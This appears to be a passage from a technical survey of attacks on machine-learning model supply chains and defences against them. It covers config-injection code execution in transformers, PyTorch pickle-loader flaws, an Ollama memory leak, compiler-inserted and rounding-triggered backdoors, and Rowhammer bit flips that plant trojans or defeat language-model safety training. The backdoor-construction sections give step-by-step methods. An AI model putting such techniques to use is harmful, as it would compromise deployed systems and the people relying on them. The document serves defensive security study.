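Many companies forbid their staff to turn on trust_remote_code and rely on the transformers library to block any code that comes with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that for about six months let a line in config.json run an attacker's code even when the user had left the option off.

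Three design decisions combined to cause the vulnerability. When the transformers library read a configuration file, it copied every entry into the model's settings, including entries meant only for the library's internal use. One of these entries chose the software that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. A newer feature allowed that software to be a "kernel", a package that the library downloaded from Hugging Face and ran. The library didn't ask for permission before running a kernel, because its permission option covered only the model's own code.

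The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which people downloaded about 232 million times while it was open. That number greatly overstates the exposure, because an attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. People downloaded kernels about 1.7 million times in the same period, less than 1% as often. Pluto Security argues that this concentrated the risk, since the package is common on servers with graphics processors, where companies keep valuable data. This is plausible, but the number of vulnerable installations was still probably much closer to the smaller figure. Neither figure is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

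Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security reported it. The new version ignores the internal entry when it appears in a downloaded file, and it refuses kernels from outside an official collection unless the user has set trust_remote_code. The first change blocks only two named entries, so it would not block an internal entry with similar powers added in a later version. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted entries.

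The public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine corrections. Nearly three months after the fix, the affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The record also lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, a wider range than Pluto Security gives. A company running a release older than 4.56.0 therefore can't tell from the record alone whether it is affected, and upgrading is simpler than investigating.

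The transformers library had a similar fault in its support for LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, version 5.2.0 read trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file during part of the loading, overriding the user's choice. An attacker could thus grant permission on the victim's behalf. Libraries can prevent this kind of mistake by accepting the setting only from the person loading the model.

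### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch saves models as pickle files inside a container. To make them safer to open, its developers wrote a restricted loader. It runs the pickle instructions but lets them call only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. The weights_only option turns this loader on and has been enabled by default since version 2.6.

Cautious users of earlier versions turned on the restricted loader themselves, but it did not fully protect them. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (18 April 2025) reports that a malicious file could run commands even with the restricted loader on. Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0.

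Accounts of the cause differ. A commenter on the Red Hat bug report opened by Hanwate (2025) inferred from the fix that the cause was an old PyTorch format based on tar archives, which the loader still read without restrictions. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (InfoconDB), the conference abstract by the researchers who found the flaw, attributes it to TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program. In both accounts, the list of permitted functions worked for ordinary files, but PyTorch also accepted a kind of file that the list didn't cover.

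Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in the interpreter itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the restricted loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries (tables of names and values) to objects of other types. The loader also failed to check the number of elements stated in a file against the amount of data the file contained. An attacker could use a malicious file to exploit these mistakes, corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The attack needs no forbidden function, so a shorter list of permitted functions would not have prevented it. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, and OSV published the advisory on 27 January 2026. Companies that upgraded only to version 2.6, which fixed the first flaw, are still exposed to the second.

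### A format without code still needs a careful reader

GGUF, a format for storing large language models so that they load quickly, holds weights and descriptions but no instructions that call functions. Even so, a flaw in the code that read GGUF files in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, could leak private data from the server.

A GGUF file states the shape and position of each array of weights. Suppose it declares an array of 1,000 by 1,000 four-byte numbers, or 4,000,000 bytes, but contains only 4,000 bytes. A correct reader would reject the file, but Ollama read past the end of the data when it converted a model to a different number format. In this example, it could copy almost 4 million bytes of whatever else was in its memory into the new model file as if they were weights. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that an attacker could get those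 bytes by having Ollama upload the new model to a server of their choice.

The leaked memory might include access keys, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and other users' conversations. Ollama's programming language, Go, normally stops programs from reading past the end of their data, but The Hacker News reports that this part of Ollama used a Go package called "unsafe", which bypasses those protections. Like the faulty image decoder described earlier, Ollama used a size stated in the file without checking it, though it read too much data rather than writing too much.

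Ollama 0.17.1 checks each array's declared position and size against the length of the file before reading the array. The converter also has its own length check. For anyone who couldn't upgrade, MITRE recommended accepting connections only from trusted networks, putting a separate program in front of Ollama to require a password, and blocking the server's outgoing connections so that stolen data could not leave.

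*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the company that found the flaw, counts about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet. It describes Ollama as open to all networks by default, but according to MITRE's record, the default is to accept connections only from the same machine. If the record is right, those 300,000 servers are exposed because their owners changed a setting, and a laptop running Ollama with its default settings was not reachable from outside. On 4 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no exploitation of the flaw.

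### How well the defences work

Saving weights as safetensors is the simplest defence, and for most new models it takes very little work. The format stores only the weights and one block of descriptive text, which removes the risk from pickle, and it has passed independent security audits. But it protects only the reading of the weights, so Uni2TS users were still exposed to attacks through other parts of the loading process. Models that contain unusual objects may also be hard to convert.

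For the pickle files that remain, PyTorch's restricted loader is a strong defence, but it also blocks some widely used models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the loader rejects by default. People downloaded those 219 about 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the rejected functions come from reputable libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions to the loader's list of allowed functions, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restricted loader off so that their models would open.

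Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to tailor the list of permitted classes and functions to each library. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall reads the library's source code and works out which classes and functions a genuine model could need. It makes one list of what the model file may import (767 to 1,816 items for the libraries they tested) and another of what it may call (61 to 64 items). If a file imports something else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and stops with an error only if the program tries to use the dummy. This lets a harmless model load even if it mentions an unlisted function that it never needs.

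The PickleBall paper compares PickleBall with the restricted loader and two scanners that look for suspicious function calls. The test used 84 malicious files and 252 apparently harmless models from 16 libraries.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
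| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall opened more models than the restricted loader for only four libraries, which were flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. The restricted loader opened none of their 95 models and PickleBall opened 46. On the other 12 libraries, the restricted loader opened every model, while PickleBall failed on two. Most of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models, where the file and the library's source code use different names for the same function. PickleBall analyses each version of a library once, which takes a median of 14 seconds, and adds less than a millisecond to a typical load.

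The perfect score against malicious files calls for some caution because the attackers who made those files had no reason to work around PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who did could combine permitted functions in a harmful way. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis could read it.

The scanners' miss rates, 10.7% for ModelScan and 47.6% for ModelTracer, may be too low. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from collections that earlier scanning studies had assembled, so the test leaves out files that nobody has caught. Like Hydra's block-list, scanners recognise only the functions on their lists. They also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked parts of a harmless flair model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and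 the library's source code to clear it. Few users will do that, and users who often see such warnings will probably learn to ignore them. Scanning still makes sense for a site like Hugging Face, which can remove known malware before anyone downloads it, but a company shouldn't open a file just because a scanner passed it.

None of these tools would have stopped the attacks through configuration files, which is the best argument for isolation. Pluto Security advises loading models in a separate container with no passwords or keys, no outgoing network connection and little access to files. A malicious model can then still run code, but there is nothing worth stealing in the container and no way to send data out. However, a model in service needs some connection to the rest of the company's systems. The photo service could instead open each new download once in a sealed container, save the weights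 as safetensors, and move only that file to the server, which would load it with the service's own copy of the model code. This doesn't work if the server also needs the model's custom code, unless somebody reviews that code first. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model would remain.

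## Compiling a model for the hardware it runs on

Once the photo service has weights it trusts, it still needs a program that runs them quickly on its servers or on users' phones. A deep learning compiler produces that program by turning a model written for a framework such as PyTorch into machine code for one kind of chip.

The compiler's front end represents the model as a graph of operations and rewrites the graph to save work. One common rewrite is fusion, which merges neighbouring operations so that the chip reads its memory less often. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer that computes 0.1*x* + 0.3, followed by one that subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1. The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces both layers with 0.1*x* + 0.2. The back end then adapts each remaining operation to the chip, for instance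 by splitting a long sum among several cores, and writes the machine code.

A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to any model it compiles. An attacker can also publish a model whose weights exploit the tiny rounding differences that an unmodified compiler introduces.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, showed in 1984 that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code contains none. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) did the same to neural networks by modifying TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a small detector to the model's graph. The model still computes its normal answer, but if the detector finds a trigger in the input, the program returns the attacker's answer instead. The weights and the data stay clean, whereas training code with an altered loss function leaves its backdoor in the weights.

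The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between seven uses of the word "and", so the attacker can write almost any sentence around it. If each gap is one to nine words long, there are 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) possible patterns, and the chosen one did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. In a picture, the trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel patch whose colours differ by a single step, which nobody would notice.

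The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones. These results are less surprising than they look, because the detector is an exact rule written in code, whereas models learn most backdoors from examples. But Clifford and colleagues concede that JPEG compression or random noise could destroy the trigger in this version. An attacker targeting the photo service would have to design a picture that still contained the pattern after resizing.

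To see whether an inspector could find the backdoor, Clifford and colleagues compiled BERT, a language model, for ordinary processors and examined the result with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The program's top level looked the same as in a clean copy. One function further down called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The names of those functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes a finished program can remove the names, and Ghidra already found 114 functions without meaningful names. Clifford and colleagues consider detection intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the attack. The backdoor would be much easier to find by comparing the program with a clean copy, but making one requires a compiler that the inspector trusts.

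The malicious code could reach the photo service in three ways. The company might download a model that someone else has compiled, it might install a prebuilt compiler that contains the code, or a contributor might add support for a new chip to an open-source compiler and hide the code in that contribution. Retraining the model does not help in the last two cases, because the compiler will add the backdoor again the next time it runs.

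### Three meanings of "the same model"

Chen and colleagues studied official, unmodified compilers. They wrote *M* for the original model and *C* for the compiled one, and distinguished three standards that a compiler might meet:

- **Semantic equivalence:** *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, so every score is identical.
- **Decision equivalence:** the highest score belongs to the same answer in both versions for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
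- **Observable decision equivalence:** the two versions give the same answer on every input in a finite set that somebody has tested.

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, and ran 100 random test pictures through each combination. The scores differed every time, by less than a millionth, but the answers matched. The compilers therefore failed the strictest standard, which requires identical scores, and met the loosest, which requires matching answers on the test pictures. Nobody can directly test the middle standard, which requires matching answers on every possible picture, because even a small picture has far too many possible versions.

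A hundred pictures is also a small sample. In the paper's later experiments on full test sets, compiled versions of untampered models gave different answers from the originals on up to 0.06% of pictures.

### When rounding changes a decision

The scores differ because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic,

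(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

In the 32-bit format that many models use, these two sums happen to come out equal, but longer ones often don't. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100 by 100 grid with 0.01 and had two Nvidia chips add up the squares of the entries. The exact answer is 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905, because the two chips group the additions differently.

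A difference this small matters only when the model is almost undecided. Suppose answer *a* has the highest score *s_a* before compilation and answer *b* has the second highest, *s_b*. If compiling changes the scores by δ_a and δ_b, the decision moves from *a* to *b* when

δ_b − δ_a > *s_a* − *s_b*.

The rounding difference has to exceed the gap between the two highest scores. The table shows this for two photos, using a model that picks the higher of two scores.

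| | Nearly tied photo | Clear-cut photo |
|---|---|---|
| "Block" and "allow" scores before compiling | 0.5000003 and 0.5000000 | 3.1000000 and 0.5000000 |
| Gap | 0.0000003 | 2.6 |
| Change to "block" and to "allow" | −0.0000002 and +0.0000002 | −0.0000002 and +0.0000002 |
| Scores after compiling | 0.5000001 and 0.5000002 | 3.0999998 and 0.5000002 |
| Decision | Changes from "block" to "allow" | Stays "block" |

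The clear-cut photo has a 93% probability of "block", so rounding errors would have to be 6.5 million times larger to change its outcome. If a site uses a cut-off, such as 0.8, rounding errors can also change the outcome for photos that score almost exactly 0.8.

### Turning a rounding difference into a backdoor

An attacker wants the trigger to work on clear-cut photos too, so the model has to amplify the tiny difference. Chen and colleagues do this at the first activation layer. Many activation layers replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged, so they treat a number just below zero differently from one just above it.

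The attacker first designs a trigger, a small patch in the corner of the picture, that pushes certain internal values higher than any clean picture does. The attacker then runs clean and triggered pictures through the original and compiled versions of the first few layers, looking for a threshold that these values exceed only in the compiled version and only on triggered pictures. Finally, the attacker builds this threshold into the model by subtracting it just before the activation layer.

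Suppose one internal value behaves as follows, with a threshold of 5.0000005.

| Picture and version | Value | After subtracting the threshold | After the activation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 1.2 | about −3.8 | 0 |
| Clean, compiled | 1.2 | about −3.8 | 0 |
| Triggered, original | 5.0000000 | −0.0000005 | 0 |
| Triggered, compiled | 5.0000010 | +0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |

Three of the four cases now give exactly zero. A later layer that multiplies the value by two million would turn the fourth into 1 and leave the others at 0, a difference the rest of the model can use. In the third step, the attacker retrains the later layers to give the right answer in the first three cases and the answer the attacker wants in the fourth. A compiled program usually lacks the code for computing gradients, so the attacker approximates them with the original model's gradients.

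Chen and colleagues tested the method on six image models, with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware. They report 100% success after compilation and 100% agreement on clean pictures, though their detailed tables give 96.6% to 100% for success and 99.91% to 100% for agreement, which hardly changes the conclusion. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. The doctored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than untouched ones, but a company that downloads a model has no untouched copy to compare it with.

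The attack can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. A model aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.8% of pictures containing the trigger. Under the five other combinations, it gave that answer about as often as expected by chance. Backdoors built without this restriction sometimes worked under other compilers too, but not reliably, so the attack works best when the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use. The models were small image classifiers, with at most 21 million weights and inputs no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

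### What the 31 popular models show

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled the 100 most downloaded image models they could find on Hugging Face with PyTorch. For each model, they adjusted the pixels of ordinary pictures until its two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled version gave a different answer. If it did, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as the two versions' answers still differed at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found one for 31 of the 100 models. One of the models they studied, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had almost 230 million downloads in a month.

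Nobody planted backdoors in these 31 popular models, and the result doesn't mean that people should stop using them. The triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels, which would leave about half of a standard 224-by-224 picture fixed. An attacker who can alter a photo that heavily could probably fool the model more easily with an ordinary adversarial example. The search also starts by making the model undecided, so it doesn't produce a patch that forces a chosen answer onto any photo.

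Checking the original model therefore cannot confirm every decision of the compiled one. If the photo service wrongly publishes a photo, an engineer who runs it through the uncompiled model may get "block" and find nothing wrong. The other 69 models are not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a trigger.

### A compiler fault in a commercial service

Compilers have also changed the output of a widely used product without any attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how its chatbot, Claude, sometimes dropped the most probable next word when running on Google's TPU chips. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, XLA, moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same word as most probable then gave different results, and that word could be dropped.

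Anthropic found the symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. For some batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

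Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers eventually found the problem through users' complaints. The company switched to the exact method and ran more operations in 32 bits, which it says reduced efficiency slightly.

### Later experiments on chips and language models

The idea of a model that misbehaves in only one environment is slightly older than the compiler attack. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) described a classifier that an attacker manipulates to flip its answers in one deployment environment, and argued that researchers should verify the deployed model instead of its theoretical version. Two studies from 2026 extend the idea, but neither reruns Chen and colleagues' experiment.

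Möller and colleagues changed only the chip and kept the software the same. They adjusted an image model until its top two labels for a chosen photo were nearly tied, then reordered some of its arithmetic or flipped five bits in its weights until two chips labeled the photo differently. The attacker makes these changes before publishing the model. Across five Nvidia platforms, at least 94% of attempts succeeded for every pair of platforms that round differently, and the median model kept 99.8% of its performance. However, each backdoor works only for photos chosen in advance, and success fell sharply when the attacker tried to include more than four.

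Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, attacked seven language models with 1 to 8 billion weights on simple either-or tasks, such as whether to approve a medical treatment. The attack succeeded on 85.1% of triggered prompts with PyTorch's compiler, 61.7% with a method that records and replays the graphics processor's work, and 95.4% when the victim rounded the weights to 8-bit numbers. When they moved models built for PyTorch's compiler to the inference server vLLM, the average success rate fell to 55.3%.

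Those rates should be compared with the untouched models', because on the medical task the smallest model gave the attacker's answer to every triggered prompt before anyone had altered it. The attack's main effect there was to make the model answer correctly 84% of the time when the optimisation was off, so that it would look mostly normal to an auditor.

### Defences and their price

Briefly retraining a downloaded model on trusted data is a defence against weights that exploit rounding. These backdoors depend on thresholds or near-ties set to within a few millionths, so small changes to the weights tend to break them. In the experiments of Möller and colleagues, a single training step left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Wang and colleagues cut the backdoors' success rate to 2% or less. Chen and colleagues had weaker results. On three models, success fell from about 100% to between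 5% and 24%, where chance would give 1% to 10%. Natural triggers also survived. The company needs labelled examples and a little computing time, and has to repeat its accuracy tests afterwards. Retraining does not protect against a malicious compiler.

More precise arithmetic shrinks the rounding differences but doesn't reliably prevent these attacks. Möller and colleagues' attack succeeded even in 32-bit arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' attack still worked on 77% of triggered prompts at higher precision, although the backdoor became much easier to notice in the unoptimised model. Forcing every machine to round identically would remove the differences, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this is much slower and takes a lot of engineering work. TAO instead accepts results that fall within a tolerance for each operation. A backdoor that relies on normal rounding would probably pass this check, because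 every operation is carried out correctly.

Mathematical proofs about a model can miss the problem for a similar reason. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a network altered to amplify rounding errors about a million times. A certification tool that assumed exact arithmetic still certified the network's answers on 9,549 of 10,000 test images.

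To guard against a malicious compiler, Clifford and colleagues recommend refusing precompiled models and compilers whose source code nobody can check. Checking the source is slow because automatic tools look for programming errors and ImpNet contains none, so a person would have to read the code line by line. AI agents can now help to find ordinary compiler bugs, but Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, reported a cost of $10,000 for an afternoon. Newer models released a day after the article may have cut the cost of finding each serious bug to about a fifth of what it was. Users can also run every input twice, once with faint noise added, and raise an alarm if the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could survive the noise.

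The photo service should test the compiled program as well as the original model, whichever threat it worries about. Accuracy tests will not find a hidden trigger, so the company also needs to run backdoor detectors on the compiled program. Some detectors reconstruct a trigger from the model's gradients. PyTorch can still compute gradients after compilation, but a stand-alone program from another compiler usually can't, so the company can only use detectors that work from inputs and outputs. The results apply to only one combination of compiler, settings and chip, so the company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes any of these.

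The service can also keep the uncompiled model and rerun a random sample of live uploads through it. Neither kind of backdoor exists in the uncompiled version, so a triggered photo would get two different answers. With a million uploads a day and a sample of 1%, the company would rerun 10,000 photos, adding little to its computing bill. At the disagreement rate Chen and colleagues measured in untouched models, staff would have to check up to six harmless mismatches a day. An attacker who used the trigger 100 times would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who used it 460 times would have a 99% chance. An attacker who needed to publish only one photo would almost certainly go undetected.

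## Changing a model's weights in memory

The photo service loads its weights from disk when the server starts and may then keep them in memory for weeks. If some of the weights change in memory, the program will still calculate correctly, but with the wrong weights. The files on disk stay unchanged, as they do when an intruder overwrites the process's memory.

### What one bit is worth

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*, which together stand for the number

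(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, *e* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *f* is 0, because 2^(−1) = 0.5. The table shows what that weight becomes when a single bit flips.

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction afterwards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
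| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than a thousandth of its value. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Suppose the weight normally multiplies an input of 0.2 and so contributes 0.1 to a sum of several hundred similar terms. After the flip it contributes about 6,554, and the other terms hardly affect the sum.

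Many companies save memory by storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which the program multiplies by a scale factor. The highest bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 64 into −64. Flipping one bit changes such a weight by at most about half its range, which limits the damage.

### Rowhammer, and what the attacker must share

Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds in a computer's main memory. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows many thousands of times between two refreshes, which can drain a neighbouring capacitor enough to flip its bit, even if the program has no permission to access it. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh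 their neighbours early, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overwhelm them by reading decoy rows as well.

The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model and use the same memory chips. If the model is in a graphics card's own memory, the attacker generally needs to run programs on that card. Someone who can only upload photos cannot do this, but another customer on a shared cloud server might be able to, as might an intruder who has broken in over the network.

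The attacker also has to find the weak memory cells, which differ from chip to chip, and get the operating system to place the right part of the model in them. In most of the research, the attacker has a copy of the weights and uses it to work out which bits are worth flipping. Anyone can get a copy if the company uses an open model.

### From 2019 to graphics memory

Rakin and co-authors published an early version of the attack, called the bit-flip attack, in 2019. According to *TFL* (2026), such attacks typically use gradients, as training does, but to find the bits that would raise the loss most if flipped. Flipping a few of these bits can ruin a model.

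For years, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer against models only in main memory, although most large models run on graphics cards. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight weak bits in the four memory banks they tested. They then attacked five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights, moving each model around in memory so that a weak bit fell on a different weight each time.

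Flipping one highest exponent bit was enough to severely damage all five models. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, VGG16's from 72.22% to 0.08% and AlexNet's from 56.66% to 0.10%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 placements per model, but trying eight placements was enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. When the weak bit fell in the fraction, no model lost more than 0.08 percentage points. None of the weak bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format were not seriously damaged.

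Three more attacks on graphics memory, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, besides corrupting data, they can alter page tables, the records of which program may use which part of memory. An attacker who controls these tables can read or rewrite a model's weights directly. GPUBreach then takes over the whole computer.

The number of flips has also grown quickly. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the same type of card more intensively and counted about 114,000 weak bits per gigabyte, against 16 in the GPUHammer study. An A5000 card had about 377,000. With that many weak bits, an attacker is much more likely to find one that suits a particular weight.

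An attacker can also flip a bit in the code that uses the weights, instead of in the weights themselves. The GPUBreach researchers changed one branch in a library's code in graphics memory and cut accuracy from 80% to 0%, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* that such an attack evades all known defences, because those defences monitor the model and not the code.

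Language models have billions of weights but can be just as fragile. In *SBFA* (2025), flipping one chosen bit makes Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models score below random guessing on two standard tests. The altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a search for unusually large numbers would miss it. An attacker who wants the damage to go unnoticed needs more flips. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that flips about 50 bits to make a model's answers much worse while keeping its text fluent. An older attack needed only three flips, but it made the model produce nonsense. Another used fewer than 25 to get past a model's safety training.

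An attacker can use bit flips found on an open model against a company's product built on that model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on an open language model also removed at least half the accuracy of models that combine it with image recognition, without a new search for bits to flip.

### Backdoors that exist only in memory

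An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a deployed model by flipping bits. *TBT* (2019) introduced the method, but it assumed the attacker could flip any bit, and needed 84 flips for one small classifier. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to carry out the whole attack on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that needs to flip only one bit. The attacker picks a weight in the model's last layer, where each weight connects one internal value to one answer, and finds a bit that would raise the weight if flipped, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then designs the trigger, a faint pattern that raises that internal value from, say, 0.1 to 10. On a photo with the trigger, the altered weight adds 15 to the score for the attacker's answer. On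 a normal photo it adds 0.15 instead of 0.075, which rarely changes the model's answer.

The flip can be temporary or permanent. If the attacker makes it just before the training code saves the model, the backdoor ends up in the saved file.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected in *ROBBIN* that hammering a row flips every weak cell in it, not just the one the attacker wants. They tested OneFlip on three memory modules from different manufacturers. On the two with more weak cells, a small classifier's accuracy on normal pictures fell from 90.2% to 77.7% and 64.2%, and the trigger worked only 83.2% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. Their own attack, ROBBIN, maps a module's weak cells, then builds the backdoor from whatever flips that module produces.

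| Attack | Model and pictures | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | ResNet-18, small photos | 1 | 87.45% → 87.44% | 99.96% |
| OneFlip | VGG-16, traffic signs | 1 | 90.85% → 90.69% | 99.35% |
| OneFlip | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1 | 81.07% → 81.07% | 99.33% |
| ROBBIN | ResNet-20 (8-bit), small photos | 70–86 | 90.73% → about 85% | about 90% |
| ROBBIN | VGG-16 (8-bit), small photos | 201–434 | 93.56% → about 91% | over 90% |

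The bit flips account for only part of ROBBIN's success rates. The researchers had optimised its trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, to fool the model. On one module, the patch alone produced the attacker's answer for 62% of pictures when the model used 8-bit weights and 49% when it used 32-bit weights. Adding the flips raised those figures to 95% and 90%.

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, extended the method to computers whose processor and built-in graphics chip share one memory. A program on the processor corrupted a model that the graphics chip was about to use, with an average success rate of 88.9% over six configurations. However, their attacker pauses the victim's program twice. On Linux, an ordinary account can pause only its own programs, so the attacker would need the account running the victim's program or an administrator's account, and either would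 allow much simpler attacks.

### When bits flip by accident

Heat, voltage changes and stray particles can flip bits too. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults in six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights. They flipped random bits in a graphics card's registers, which hold the numbers for the current calculation, so each fault affected one calculation. A flipped bit in a stored weight would affect every answer until the server reloads the model.

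One random flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips disturbed 85.6%. Most of the disturbed runs crashed, which alerts the operator. The crashes often happened because a flip had produced an invalid memory address.

Silently wrong output was much rarer. The researchers counted any change in the generated text as wrong. Flips in the lowest bits caused such changes in under 1% of runs, while flips in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused them in up to 24.2% of runs in the Llama models. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. The study doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

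A random flip in a 32-bit number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, while an attacker can aim for that bit every time. The choice of weight also matters. Chai and colleagues found that flipping the sign bit did far less harm than flipping the highest exponent bit, but Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8% by flipping two sign bits in carefully chosen weights. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different kinds of model and memory.

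### Error correction, checks and separate machines

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the graphics card's memory. Many systems run with it turned off for these reasons. It would have stopped every attack on graphics memory before GPUThor.

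GPUThor sometimes flips two or three bits in the same block. Across four cards with error correction off, the researchers found 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour, which they estimate would keep a cloud server down for 5.5 hours a day. They also took control of the host computer after about four days of preparation. Error correction is still worthwhile for the photo service, because it turns most attempts to corrupt weights into crashes. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in the count of corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

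The company can also compute a fingerprint of the weights when it loads the model, store it on another machine, and regularly compare it with a new fingerprint of the copy in memory. One forward pass reads nearly every weight once, so a check moves roughly as much data as one pass. Checking after every thousand passes would add an estimated 0.1% to the memory traffic. Decisions made between a flip and the next check could still be wrong. The check should also cover the program's code, because a flip there would not change the weights' fingerprint.

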